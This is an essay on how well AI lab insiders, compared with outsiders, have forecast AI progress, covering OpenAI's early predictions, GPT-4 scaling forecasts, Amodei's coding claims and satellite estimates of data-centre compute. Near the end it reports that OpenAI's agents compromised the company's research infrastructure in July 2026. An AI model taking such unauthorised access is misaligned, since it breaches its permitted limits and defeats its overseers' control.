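| A program beats the best players at one-on-one Dota 2 | June 2017 | July 2017 | A month late. OpenAI's program won on 11 August |
| A robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, spins a pen or rotates Chinese balls | June 2017 | December 2017 | Nearly two years late. OpenAI's hand solved a cube in October 2019, but failed on most of the hardest scrambles |
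| OpenAI completely solves adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) | July 2017 | End of August 2017 | Wrong. In June 2022 the best system still misclassified a third of altered images on CIFAR-10, a simple benchmark |
| Robotics is "completely solved" | July 2017 | July 2020 | Wrong. OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team by mid-2021 |
| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2017 | July 2020 | Years late |
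| AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2017 | July 2020 | About five years late. OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the 2025 world finals for university teams |
| There are convincing chatbots, though none passes the Turing test | July 2017 | July 2020 | Arguably right. Human raters scored Google's Meena, from January 2020, at 79% for sensible and specific replies, against 86% for people |
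| Deep-learning hardware speeds up tenfold a year for four to five years | July 2017 | 2021–22 | Wrong. It sped up perhaps a hundredfold in total |
| An overnight experiment uses enough compute to have a chance of producing AGI | July 2017 | July 2021 at the earliest | Wrong about the compute |
| OpenAI solves AI safety, "at least in broad strokes" | January 2018 | January 2021 | Wrong |
| OpenAI plays unrestricted Dota against any professional team that wants to enter | December 2018 | March 2019 | Slightly late. OpenAI beat the world champions in April, with only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters |
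| OpenAI shows a robot hand doing all three tricks from the 2017 list | December 2018 | March 2019 | About seven months late, and only for the cube |
| OpenAI's models write short stories | December 2018 | End of 2019 | Right. GPT-2 could write passable ones by February |
| OpenAI has a good dialogue bot | December 2018 | End of 2019 | Nearly three years late, if ChatGPT was the first |

OpenAI's leaders predicted best when they already had a program that was nearly good enough, which gave them evidence outsiders lacked. By 12 July 2017 their Dota program had beaten their top test player and was getting stronger with every day of training, although people could still beat it by playing strangely. Altman may have seen early versions of GPT-2 before he wrote his email, since OpenAI announced the model two months later.

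Private results could also mislead people inside the labs. In July 2017, Sutskever reported that a defence against adversarial examples was "starting to work" and predicted that OpenAI would solve the problem in seven weeks. Such defences have often failed once researchers designed attacks against them.

### Right about compute, wrong about how much

Sutskever's main claim, that hardware would limit what researchers could achieve, has held up well. Many later advances came from running known methods at a much larger scale. This wasn't obvious even at OpenAI. In an interview quoted in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Wojciech Zaremba, another co-founder, recalled that some people there had thought reinforcement learning might be a dead end. He said it was "a big surprise" that existing methods could play Dota so well with enough compute.

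But Sutskever greatly overestimated how much compute he would have. Hardware that speeds up tenfold a year is 10,000 times faster after four years and 100,000 times faster after five. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, was only about a hundred times faster than a good GPU from 2017, and part of that gain came from less precise arithmetic.

This error explains some of his other mistakes. If OpenAI had bought the 5,000 GPUs he wanted and kept replacing them with the chips he expected, its cluster would have run at up to 50,000 petaflop/s by July 2020. A ten-day run at that speed would have used 500,000 petaflop/s-days, about 137 times the compute used to train GPT-3. Meta used slightly less than that to train Llama 3.1 in 2024, and it took more than two months.

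By the time labs had trained models of that size, their chatbots were thoroughly convincing, and AI systems reached the top of programming contests about a year later. If the chips had arrived when Sutskever expected, he might have been roughly right about the contests, although researchers also improved their training methods in the meantime. His robotics forecast would have been wrong even with faster chips, since nobody had solved robotics by 2024 either.

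The AGI prediction depended on the same chips. By July 2021, half a day on the imagined cluster would have provided 250,000 petaflop/s-days, which is close to outside estimates of GPT-4's entire training compute. Sutskever said only that there would be a chance of AGI "given the right algorithm", and that finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. So he was predicting AGI in 2023–25 at the earliest, and few people would say it had arrived by then.

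He expected such fast hardware partly because it was publicly known that neural networks can divide their work among many processors and that companies were designing chips to exploit this. He had also heard privately about unreleased designs. One chip designer had said that within two years he could build a card that would put OpenAI almost level with Google, if OpenAI had enough of them. Sutskever thought Cerebras's design was far better still, "if they're real". These conversations may have made his forecast worse, since people with hardware to sell have reason to promise a lot. But public information could lead to the same mistake. Hypermind's participants, who had OpenAI's public trend line to go on, also expected compute to grow too quickly in 2021.

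### The wrong route

Like Brockman, Sutskever thought the main route to AGI was self-play. In self-play, a program's opponent is always about as good as it is, so the program always has something to learn. Simple rules can therefore produce very complex strategies, which he described as getting "something out of nothing". He expected researchers to find the algorithm for AGI by having programs compete in a simulated world.

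OpenAI made its biggest advances by training models to predict text instead. David Luan, who was roughly OpenAI's 30th employee and led its engineering, discussed this in the Latent Space interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. He called learning from scratch by trial and reward "a pretty terrible way to get there quickly", because a program has to rediscover what people already know. A model that imitates human writing can skip much of that work. Luan said this in 2024, with the benefit of hindsight. He also expected reinforcement learning to become useful again when combined with language models, which is how OpenAI later trained o1.

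On 12 June 2017, the day Sutskever sent his update about self-play, researchers at Google published a paper introducing the transformer, the network design that OpenAI later used for every GPT model. OpenAI's plans could not have included it beforehand, because it was Google's discovery. The published parts of Sutskever's July email do not mention it. Outsiders could read the paper as soon as OpenAI's staff could.

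OpenAI's leaders also failed to predict things largely under their own control. Brockman wanted 900 employees by the end of 2020, but the company had fewer than 400 at the start of 2023. Brockman was setting a target and may not have expected to meet it, but an outsider who had seen the number could not have known whether he did.

Musk had access to much of the same information as Altman, and both knew more about OpenAI's plans than almost anyone outside, but Musk was far more pessimistic. On 26 December 2018, nine days after Altman's cheerful update, Musk wrote that OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google and DeepMind was "0%. Not 1%", unless it dramatically changed its execution and resources. Seven weeks later OpenAI announced GPT-2. Musk's forecast is hard to score because the $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 was arguably a dramatic change in resources.

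### When they expected AGI

Hao (2020) reported in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. Their answers varied widely, but half the employees thought it likely within 15 years, or by about 2035. In the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022, machine-learning researchers' combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence was around 2060.

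Some of that 25-year difference may come from what OpenAI's staff knew about scaling. But people who expect AGI soon are more likely to apply for a job at a company that exists to build it, so the staff would probably have given early dates even without secret information. The vote was mostly a way to bond, and the two groups answered different questions. It is too early to say which group was closer. MIT Technology Review published the result in Hao's article in February 2020, so any forecaster who trusted the staff's judgement could have used it after that.

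In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI "can really happen" within ten years. This is weaker evidence of what OpenAI expected, because Brockman was describing how well their fundraising was going and gave no probability of his own. A donor might give money for a 10% chance of AGI by 2028.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had predicted since 1999, when no lab had a large scaling budget, that roughly human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. He later turned his prediction into a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025. If the curve starts in 2009, when he first seems to have published it, these figures imply a median of about 2027, a 5% chance of human-level AI before 2019 and a 5% chance that it would come after 2040. The famous date of 2028 therefore makes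 his forecast sound more precise than it was.

At the end of 2011 Legg also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He expected a single system that would learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and solve simple problems it had not met before. No such system existed at the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, which could caption images, chat, play video games and control a robot arm, came closer in May 2022 but did not process sound. Like Sutskever, Legg expected progress too soon in the part of his forecast that can be checked.

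Legg has kept his date but now says more specifically what he expects by then. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. He may be clarifying what he always meant or setting an easier target.

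Legg's forecast may yet prove accurate, but he did not need private information to make it. Branwen attributes it to Legg's belief that exponential growth in computing power would drive AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec used similar reasoning in 1998 to predict that affordable computers would match the human brain in the 2020s. People who already believed this could found or join a lab, and the early dates they predicted for AI would then seem to come from inside knowledge.

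### Why Google did not build GPT-3 first

The labs' plans and hardware were not enough to predict progress, or Google would have built GPT-3 before OpenAI did. Google had invented the transformer, and Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Google Brain had over 150 times as many GPUs as OpenAI. Branwen blamed a lack of belief in scaling. He thought Google Brain was too interested in practical products to spend heavily on a speculative model, while DeepMind accepted that AGI would need a lot of compute but wanted to find the right algorithms first.

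He also thought OpenAI had less to lose by betting everything on scale, because it could not compete with DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach. This would explain why the labs behaved differently even if their researchers had thought success about equally likely.

People who worked at Google have since confirmed much of this. Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind told Fortune (2021) that the lab did not think language or scale was "the only way to go" and saw it as part of a broader portfolio. He said this 18 months after GPT-3, when DeepMind had just announced Gopher, a larger model. According to Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about DeepMind, quoted in *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, Demis Hassabis, who runs the lab, and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence".

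Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, made a similar admission about the whole company in a December 2025 talk at Stanford (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). He said that after publishing the transformer paper Google "didn't necessarily invest in scaling the compute", and that it had been too scared to release chatbots because they say dumb things (Search Engine Land, *Sergey Brin: Google 'messed up' by underinvesting in AI*). That fear explains why Google was slow to sell a chatbot, but it would not have stopped anyone from training a large model in private.

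Luan, who left OpenAI and later led Google's work on large language models, says some people at Google did believe in scaling. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, was already talking about a trillion-parameter model in 2017. Luan told Latent Space that the obstacle was how Google Brain divided up its chips. Each researcher had credits to spend on computing time, and anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to stop working. Luan thinks Google would have destroyed OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half its chips.

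*Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* (Godwin, 2023) gives another reason. Godwin, who used to work at DeepMind, agrees that the lab had the skill and resources, but says it valued publishing in leading journals, and a giant language model had no clear route to publication there. The project also lacked an obvious goal like winning at Go, and nobody knew how long GPT-3 would have to train before it became impressive. He adds that in 2019 it was "in no way clear" that reducing a model's error on internet text would produce such useful abilities. If he is right, DeepMind's doubts were reasonable on the evidence it had, and OpenAI took a risk that happened to succeed.

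These explanations are compatible, since a company that fully believed in scaling would have worked around its own credit system. They are also recollections from people who knew the outcome. But Luan, Brin, Godwin and Branwen agree that Google's lack of a GPT-3 had little to do with a shortage of chips.

OpenAI's staff did not know this at the time. Luan remembers waking up stressed every day while his colleagues were scaling up GPT-3, because he assumed that Shazeer would get there first. He overestimated Google because, as an outsider, he knew about its hardware but not its credit system. Branwen, by contrast, underestimated DeepMind. In October 2020 he thought it had nothing comparable under way, but by November it had assembled the training text for Gopher.

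An outsider who had seen and trusted the labs' private information would probably have made forecasts that were too high. They would have expected a giant language model from Google before 2020, based on its number of chips, and robots that could do almost anything by then, based on OpenAI's emails. These mistakes are not directly comparable with those of Hypermind's participants, who gave probabilities for scores on particular tests. The request for 5,000 GPUs was the most useful part of Sutskever's July 2017 email for foreseeing GPT-3, but the same email contained six predictions that were wrong or years too early.

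## Have people inside the labs forecast better than outsiders since 2021?

The predictions OpenAI's leaders made in 2017 and 2018 were mostly far too optimistic. Since 2021, people inside the labs have been good at predicting how a model they are about to train will score on measures that improve smoothly with compute. Their record on broader questions is mixed, and they have both overestimated and underestimated progress.

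### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

Shortly after OpenAI started training GPT-4, it predicted the model's final loss. It had trained smaller models by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it fitted this curve to their losses:

loss = a × C^b + c

C is again the training compute, and c is the irreducible error. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI made the prediction without using any results from the main run, and the finished model's loss was close to the curve.

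If GPT-4 cost about $45 million to train, the largest of these small models cost about $4,500. Many outsiders could have afforded that, but they could not have repeated the exercise without OpenAI's training text and methods, or without knowing the size of the planned run.

OpenAI published the prediction only as a point on a graph, so it is hard to say how good it was. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that small errors matter. Suppose the true exponent is −0.05, about the value in OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper, and a fit to the small models gives −0.055. Over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, the forecast of the first term would be less than 5% too low, but that error is equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of 2.5.

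OpenAI also tried to predict something closer to a useful skill. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems in Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work, and OpenAI found roughly this relationship:

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k)

The left-hand side is zero for a model that always succeeds, and it grows as success becomes rarer. Suppose a small model solves each problem in a group 10% of the time, and a second model with ten times the compute solves each 20% of the time. The left-hand side falls 30%, from 2.30 to 1.61. If every further tenfold increase in compute also cuts it by 30%, a model with a thousand times the compute of the second would reach 0.55, which is a pass rate of about 58%.

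OpenAI's real forecast also extended over a factor of a thousand. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It recorded its predictions before training ended, using only information from before training began. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, which shows a very accurate prediction. It wrote that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

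A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI could use a problem only if every model solved it at least once in many attempts. The method could therefore predict how much more reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that smaller models already solved occasionally, but not when a model would first solve a problem that no earlier model had solved. The second question is closer to what most forecasters want to know.

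The method would not have helped much with MMLU either. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 used about a thousandth of the compute that outsiders estimate for GPT-4. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, reports that this version answered 26% of the questions correctly, when guessing would get 25%. Someone at OpenAI with only models of that size would have had no trend to extend to GPT-4's 86.4%.

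Some trends even reversed. In Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest to find problems on which larger models do worse, the model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 did better. OpenAI gave the task as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict.

### What insiders did not expect

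OpenAI's staff underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT, even though they had the finished model. In November 2022, some employees started a betting pool on how many people would try it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison (2023). OpenAI announced a million users within five days, so even that guess was too low by a factor of ten. The million is OpenAI's own figure, and Korzekwa (2023) could trace it only to a tweet by Altman, but it would have to be overstated about tenfold for any of the guesses to have been high enough.

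The employees may have been too used to the technology. Brockman told Forbes, in an interview that Willison (2025) reproduces, that nobody at OpenAI had been "that enamored" by ChatGPT, and the company had shelved it for part of that autumn. Some staff had been using GPT-4 since August and could compare ChatGPT with a better model. In any case, the pool was about the public's taste, and OpenAI's private results contained little information about that.

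Paul Christiano's forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad tests a recent insider's judgement more than access to secret information. Christiano led research at OpenAI on making language models do what people want, and he left in January 2021. That November he discussed AI's chances of winning gold by 2025 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has never worked at a frontier lab. Christiano eventually put the chance at 8% or less, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), by Christiano, sets out the terms. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, and Christiano conceded the bet.

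Yudkowsky and Christiano had bet only credit for good judgement, not money. Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so Christiano reckoned that Yudkowsky had earned one bit of credit, and thought it would take a larger set of bets to learn much. Christiano had also warned that his forecast was an intuition about a field he had never worked in and that had almost no trend to extend. His intuition was partly right. He thought AI might win gold in a lucky year with easy problems, and he gave it only a 4% chance of solving the hardest one. Both of the 2025 systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth.

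Other outsiders' forecasts ranged widely. Christiano's 8% was close to the 8.6% that the XPT's experts gave a year later, and well above the superforecasters' 2.3%. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, the market on this question stood at 58% until one early trader pushed it down to 40%, so its price is not strong evidence of what people believed. A commenter on Christiano's post gave 30% but offered only intuition as a reason. Both the market and the commenter were closer than Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI ten months earlier.

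Within two years of Christiano's forecast, OpenAI had a relevant private result. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that a project called RLSlow had produced its first convincing results in mid-2023, and that they gave him confidence that the company could scale up the training of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of these models, o1, in September 2024. So for more than a year, some of OpenAI's researchers had evidence about the kind of model that would later win gold, and outsiders did not. It would be very useful to know what odds of a gold medal those researchers would have given in late 2023.

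Pachocki acknowledged in the same essay that such knowledge has limits. He wrote that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments and that "we are sometimes surprised by their results". He did not say which runs he meant, or whether the models were better or worse than expected. He added that the results become harder to interpret as models improve, partly because current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others.

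### Public predictions with deadlines

Lab leaders have also made public predictions specific enough to check. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, made two about programming at an event in March 2025, and the wording is in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). An outside AI safety organisation scored the first of them about seven months later, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

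| Prediction | Wording | Result by October 2026 | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | "three to six months" until "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | Too early, even for Anthropic alone | Redwood Research, then Anthropic |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all" of it | Not true of Anthropic in May 2026, but "may" leaves room | Anthropic |
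| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Not yet due | Nobody so far |
| Altman, October 2025 | An automated AI research intern by September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI | OpenAI |

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Redwood Research assumed he meant code at Anthropic, the reading most favorable to him, and still judged the prediction false. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's staff were merging into the company's shared codebase, although the share was near 90% on a few teams. Including scripts that people ran once and threw away would have brought the company-wide share closer to 90%. The estimate rests partly on private conversations with Anthropic's employees, so other outsiders cannot check it.

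Amodei, by contrast, told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and journalists reported that statement. But when Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams.

Anthropic's later figures suggest that the prediction was at least several months early. A spokesperson put the share at 70% to 90% in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts it at more than 80% in May. Neither figure establishes that the company had reached 90%, even by May, fourteen months after Amodei spoke. If he meant programmers everywhere, his prediction was much further off. Fortune cites a study in Science that found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions Americans posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The study's data end in 2024, so the share had probably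 risen by his deadline, but it would have needed to triple to reach 90%.

Amodei's forecast was still informative. Before February 2025 the share at Anthropic was in the low single digits, which the company didn't publish until 2026. It then rose to about half in eight months. Even an outsider who knew the starting figure and expected it to quadruple would have been much further off than Amodei. He knew that Anthropic had just released Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs programs itself, and he would have seen how his staff were using it.

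But the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it helps. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. One reader replied that anything below four times would be surprising, since programmers are still responsible for the quality of the code they merge.

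Anthropic's prediction about powerful AI is harder to score because the company worded it in several ways in the same month. It defines powerful AI as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use any interface available to a person doing digital work, and can work through complex tasks for days or weeks. Anthropic said on its website that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. In the document it sent to the White House, Anthropic (2025) wrote that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said two or three years, "maybe four", with 70 or 80% confidence.

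If no such system exists by the summer of 2027, the website's version of the forecast will have been wrong. The version for the White House will still be defensible because it said only that such a system could exist by then, and the deadline in Amodei's own version is March 2029. Redwood Research's writer expected much slower progress. He did not expect even research engineering to be fully automated at the leading company until around the start of 2032, though he thought it plausible before 2029.

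OpenAI's target of building an AI research intern is the clearest success, but OpenAI itself judged whether the target had been met. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* traces the target to Altman in October 2025, when he also promised a full AI researcher by March 2028. He said at the time that OpenAI might totally fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had met the intern target "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

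That definition leaves a lot to judgement. An AI classifier decided whether OpenAI's agents had succeeded, and people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intern also needs help, so this does not contradict the claim. But a judge who required the system to finish most multi-day tasks alone might have said that OpenAI fell short. The prediction would be better evidence of foresight if Altman had named the tasks and the pass mark in 2025 and someone else had run the test.

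### Predictions a lab can make come true

A lab has some control over whether its predictions come true. Altman had described the intern as running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, which OpenAI could buy or rent. It could also assign its researchers to the problem. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it, but has given priority to automating AI research. An OpenAI employee who knew this would predict faster progress in automating AI research than in mathematics, even if they knew no more than outsiders about how AI works.

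The labs' role in funding training runs affects how much credit they deserve for foreseeing the runs' growth. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that he and his colleagues measured scaling trends on models costing $1,000 to $10,000 and forecast that the trends would continue up to $10 billion. The forecast assumed that models would keep improving with more money, which depended on the technology and could have proved false. It also assumed that somebody would spend the money, which Amodei then helped to raise for a company he co-founded.

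The reason for the insiders' accuracy doesn't matter to an outsider trying to predict the size of the next training run. Executives who decide how much to spend have an advantage in forecasting spending that outsiders can't match by reasoning. But their success on such questions is a poor reason to trust their forecasts of what AI will be able to do in 2030.

Their control is also incomplete. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training on 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The compute it devoted to reinforcement learning fell sharply. An employee who forecast that summer's training in June, based on the company's plans, would have been wrong.

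### Why do insiders expect AI sooner?

The first results of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), from November 2025, show that the median expert expected considerably less progress than the heads of the leading labs had publicly predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute set up LEAP after the XPT to regularly survey computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry. There are three common explanations for such gaps: insiders know more, the labs attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and the labs profit when others believe in it.

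If private information were the main reason, people who share it should reach similar conclusions. But in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) state that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. This fits the complete disagreement between Musk and Altman in 2018 about OpenAI's prospects. The review's claim would be stronger with figures, and language models drafted most of the review.

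LEAP found no systematic difference between the forecasts of its industry professionals and those of its other groups of experts. This counts against the idea that working in AI commonly gives people knowledge that shortens their timelines. It is weaker evidence about the frontier labs, because many people in the industry work elsewhere and have no access to unreleased models. Before LEAP, people mostly guessed about such differences. In the discussion of the Olympiad bet, one commenter thought most people in deep learning would put the chance of gold above 16%, while Christiano supposed that most academics would agree with him, and neither had any data.

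Selection alone could produce a large gap, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that one researcher in ten expects AGI within 15 years, and that these researchers are nine times as likely as others to join a lab that is trying to build it. Half of the lab's staff would then expect AGI within 15 years, even if none of them had learned anything there. That is the same share as OpenAI's employees reportedly gave in their annual vote. Nobody has measured the true ratio, but nine does not seem too high for a small company with an unusual mission.

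The best check is what people believed before they joined a lab and after they left. Legg had settled on his date for human-level AI, and Kokotajlo had published his story of rapid progress, before either of them worked at one. Kokotajlo still expected AI to transform the world soon when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, prepared to give up valuable shares to be able to criticise the company. Commercial incentive does not easily explain his case, but two well-known people are not a representative sample.

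Incentives are easier to see in labs' public statements. Redwood Research points out that Amodei had reason to suggest both that his prediction had come true and that AI was progressing quickly. The insiders' errors partly fit their incentives. They guessed too low in the ChatGPT pool, where nobody had a commercial stake in the answer, and Christiano guessed too low after he had left. Amodei guessed too high while heading a company that was raising money. But the questions differed, and there are too few of them to establish a pattern.

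Incentives alone also fail to explain some of what the labs said. Anthropic had good reason to alarm the White House, since it was asking for action, yet its wording there was more cautious than on its website. In his essay, Pachocki asks for slower development across the industry and admits that OpenAI has not solved the problem of controlling its models, which could worry customers. But such warnings may also serve as advertising, because they suggest that the product is powerful.

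Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who often criticise exaggerated claims about AI, argue against deferring to insiders. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, a December 2024 essay written with Benedikt Ströbl, they accept that companies know how their unreleased models perform. But several companies are close to the frontier and some publish their models, so they think this puts insiders ahead by a few months at most, which matters little in a three-year forecast. They also argue that universities have just as much technical expertise, that extending a trend doesn't require much expertise, and that industry leaders have a poor record of prediction, notably on self-driving cars. In their view, the whistleblowers who eventually spoke up had relied mostly on the same speculation as everyone else.

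RLSlow is a good reason to think that an estimate of a few months is too low. The project gave OpenAI more than a year's notice of a new training method that then drove much of the progress in mathematics and programming. Companies also know their own spending plans, and Sarma and colleagues count investment among the better forecasting signals because investors risk their own money.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds for long-range forecasts despite this reply, since a year's notice is a small part of the time to 2040. It is weaker for questions about the next year or two. A writer at Redwood Research has a sensible rule for those. He believes Anthropic's specific, precise claims in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models, because the company has more safeguards against error there. He gives little weight to Amodei's remarks in interviews, even about something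 as simple as how much of Anthropic's code Claude writes.

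## How much can outsiders now see of the labs' compute, models and plans?

Outsiders can now see the labs' data centres being built, often long before anyone trains a model in them. But they know less than they did in 2020 about how much compute goes into each model. OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute when it announced the model, while the leading developers now rarely publish that figure. The insiders' advantage therefore depends on what an outsider is trying to forecast.

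### Spending and data centres

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta report their capital spending every quarter and usually tell investors roughly what to expect for the year ahead. Forecasters could read these figures in 2022 too, but AI hardware now makes up much more of the total. The totals still include spending on ordinary cloud computing and, at Amazon, warehouses. Outsiders can also learn little from them about OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their compute from larger companies.

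Announcements of data-centre deals name the labs, but the sums can be aspirations. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners said they intended to invest $500 billion in the Stargate project over four years. Outsiders had reason to wait and see what was built, because donors never paid most of the $1 billion committed to OpenAI in 2015.

Epoch AI now checks what gets built at large AI data centres. In November 2025 it announced a free public database of these sites. Their true capacity had until then been opaque, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025).

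Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the estimates work. AI chips give off so much heat that most data centres need cooling equipment outside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's staff count the cooling units and their fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They then calculate how much electricity the computers use:

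IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. To convert power to compute, Epoch AI works out which chips the owner was probably buying at the time, then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the rest of the server. It reports the result as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's computing speed.

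One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit for the building implies. For the whole site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 megawatts of IT power, the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, and a capital cost of $9.0 billion.

Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It checks them against other evidence where it can. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and it settled on 147. One of its larger mistakes was calculating 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious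 cooling fans outside, so the method doesn't work on them. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%.

A bigger problem for forecasting is that photographs don't show what the chips are doing. Epoch AI notes that a lab may use the same data centre to experiment on models, train them and run them for customers. If Google used the whole Omaha site for a single 90-day training run, with the chips working at a third of their theoretical speed, the run would use about 10²⁷ operations, more than 3,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-3. A run of the same length on a tenth of the site would use about 10²⁶. The uncertainty about how Google uses the site is therefore much larger than the uncertainty about its power. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as speculative. It also says that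 when OpenAI or Anthropic rents space in someone else's data centre, the terms are often secret.

Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, most of it on research and experiments and only a small part on the final training runs of the models it released. A forecaster who divided OpenAI's compute bill by the number of models it released would have greatly overestimated the size of each final run.

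Epoch AI also projects each site's future compute, but it lists a data centre only after construction has started, so most of its projections reach just two or three years ahead. It expects Omaha to have 4.5 times as much compute by the third quarter of 2028, with only 1.7 times as much power. Most of that projected growth depends on an assumption about which chips Google will install. Plans can also change after construction starts, as when Microsoft paused work on Fairwater's second phase in January 2025.

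Even so, this information would have been very useful to the XPT's superforecasters, who were 95% confident that nobody would spend more than $70 million on compute for one run by the end of 2024. Omaha's capital cost, spread evenly over four years, is about $550 million per 90 days. A forecaster who knew that one company owned such a site, and several like it, could hardly have been so confident.

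SemiAnalysis, a research company, also tracks data centres from satellite images, but it sells its model to businesses, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Those businesses may know things that participants in a public forecasting tournament do not. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI also disagree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that Epoch AI expected Amazon's Indiana site, built for Anthropic, to be the first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

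### Training compute

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data would not support his planned analysis, so he audited the data instead. His sample has 62 AI systems released up to 12 August 2026, of which 35 are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model, and 27 are closed. Costa chose systems that were important or had the records he needed, so his percentages describe only his sample.

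He looked for each system's training compute, taken mostly from Epoch AI's estimates, and its time horizon as measured by METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person.

| | Systems | With a compute estimate | With a METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 |

Only seven systems have both. Compute is missing for every closed system from 2026 in the sample. The compute figures are often outside estimates, so a blank usually means that the developer published nothing and the databases Costa used had no estimate either. Compute is easier to estimate for open-weight models because anyone can count their parameters, and if the developer also reveals how much text it used, simple arithmetic gives the compute.

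An analyst who wants to know how capability rises with compute therefore has seven data points, none from 2026. Costa warns against treating the missing figures as random, because whether a figure exists depends on who made the model and when. The seven points fall roughly along a line, but they can't show whether the improvement came from compute, better algorithms, better data or letting the model think for longer.

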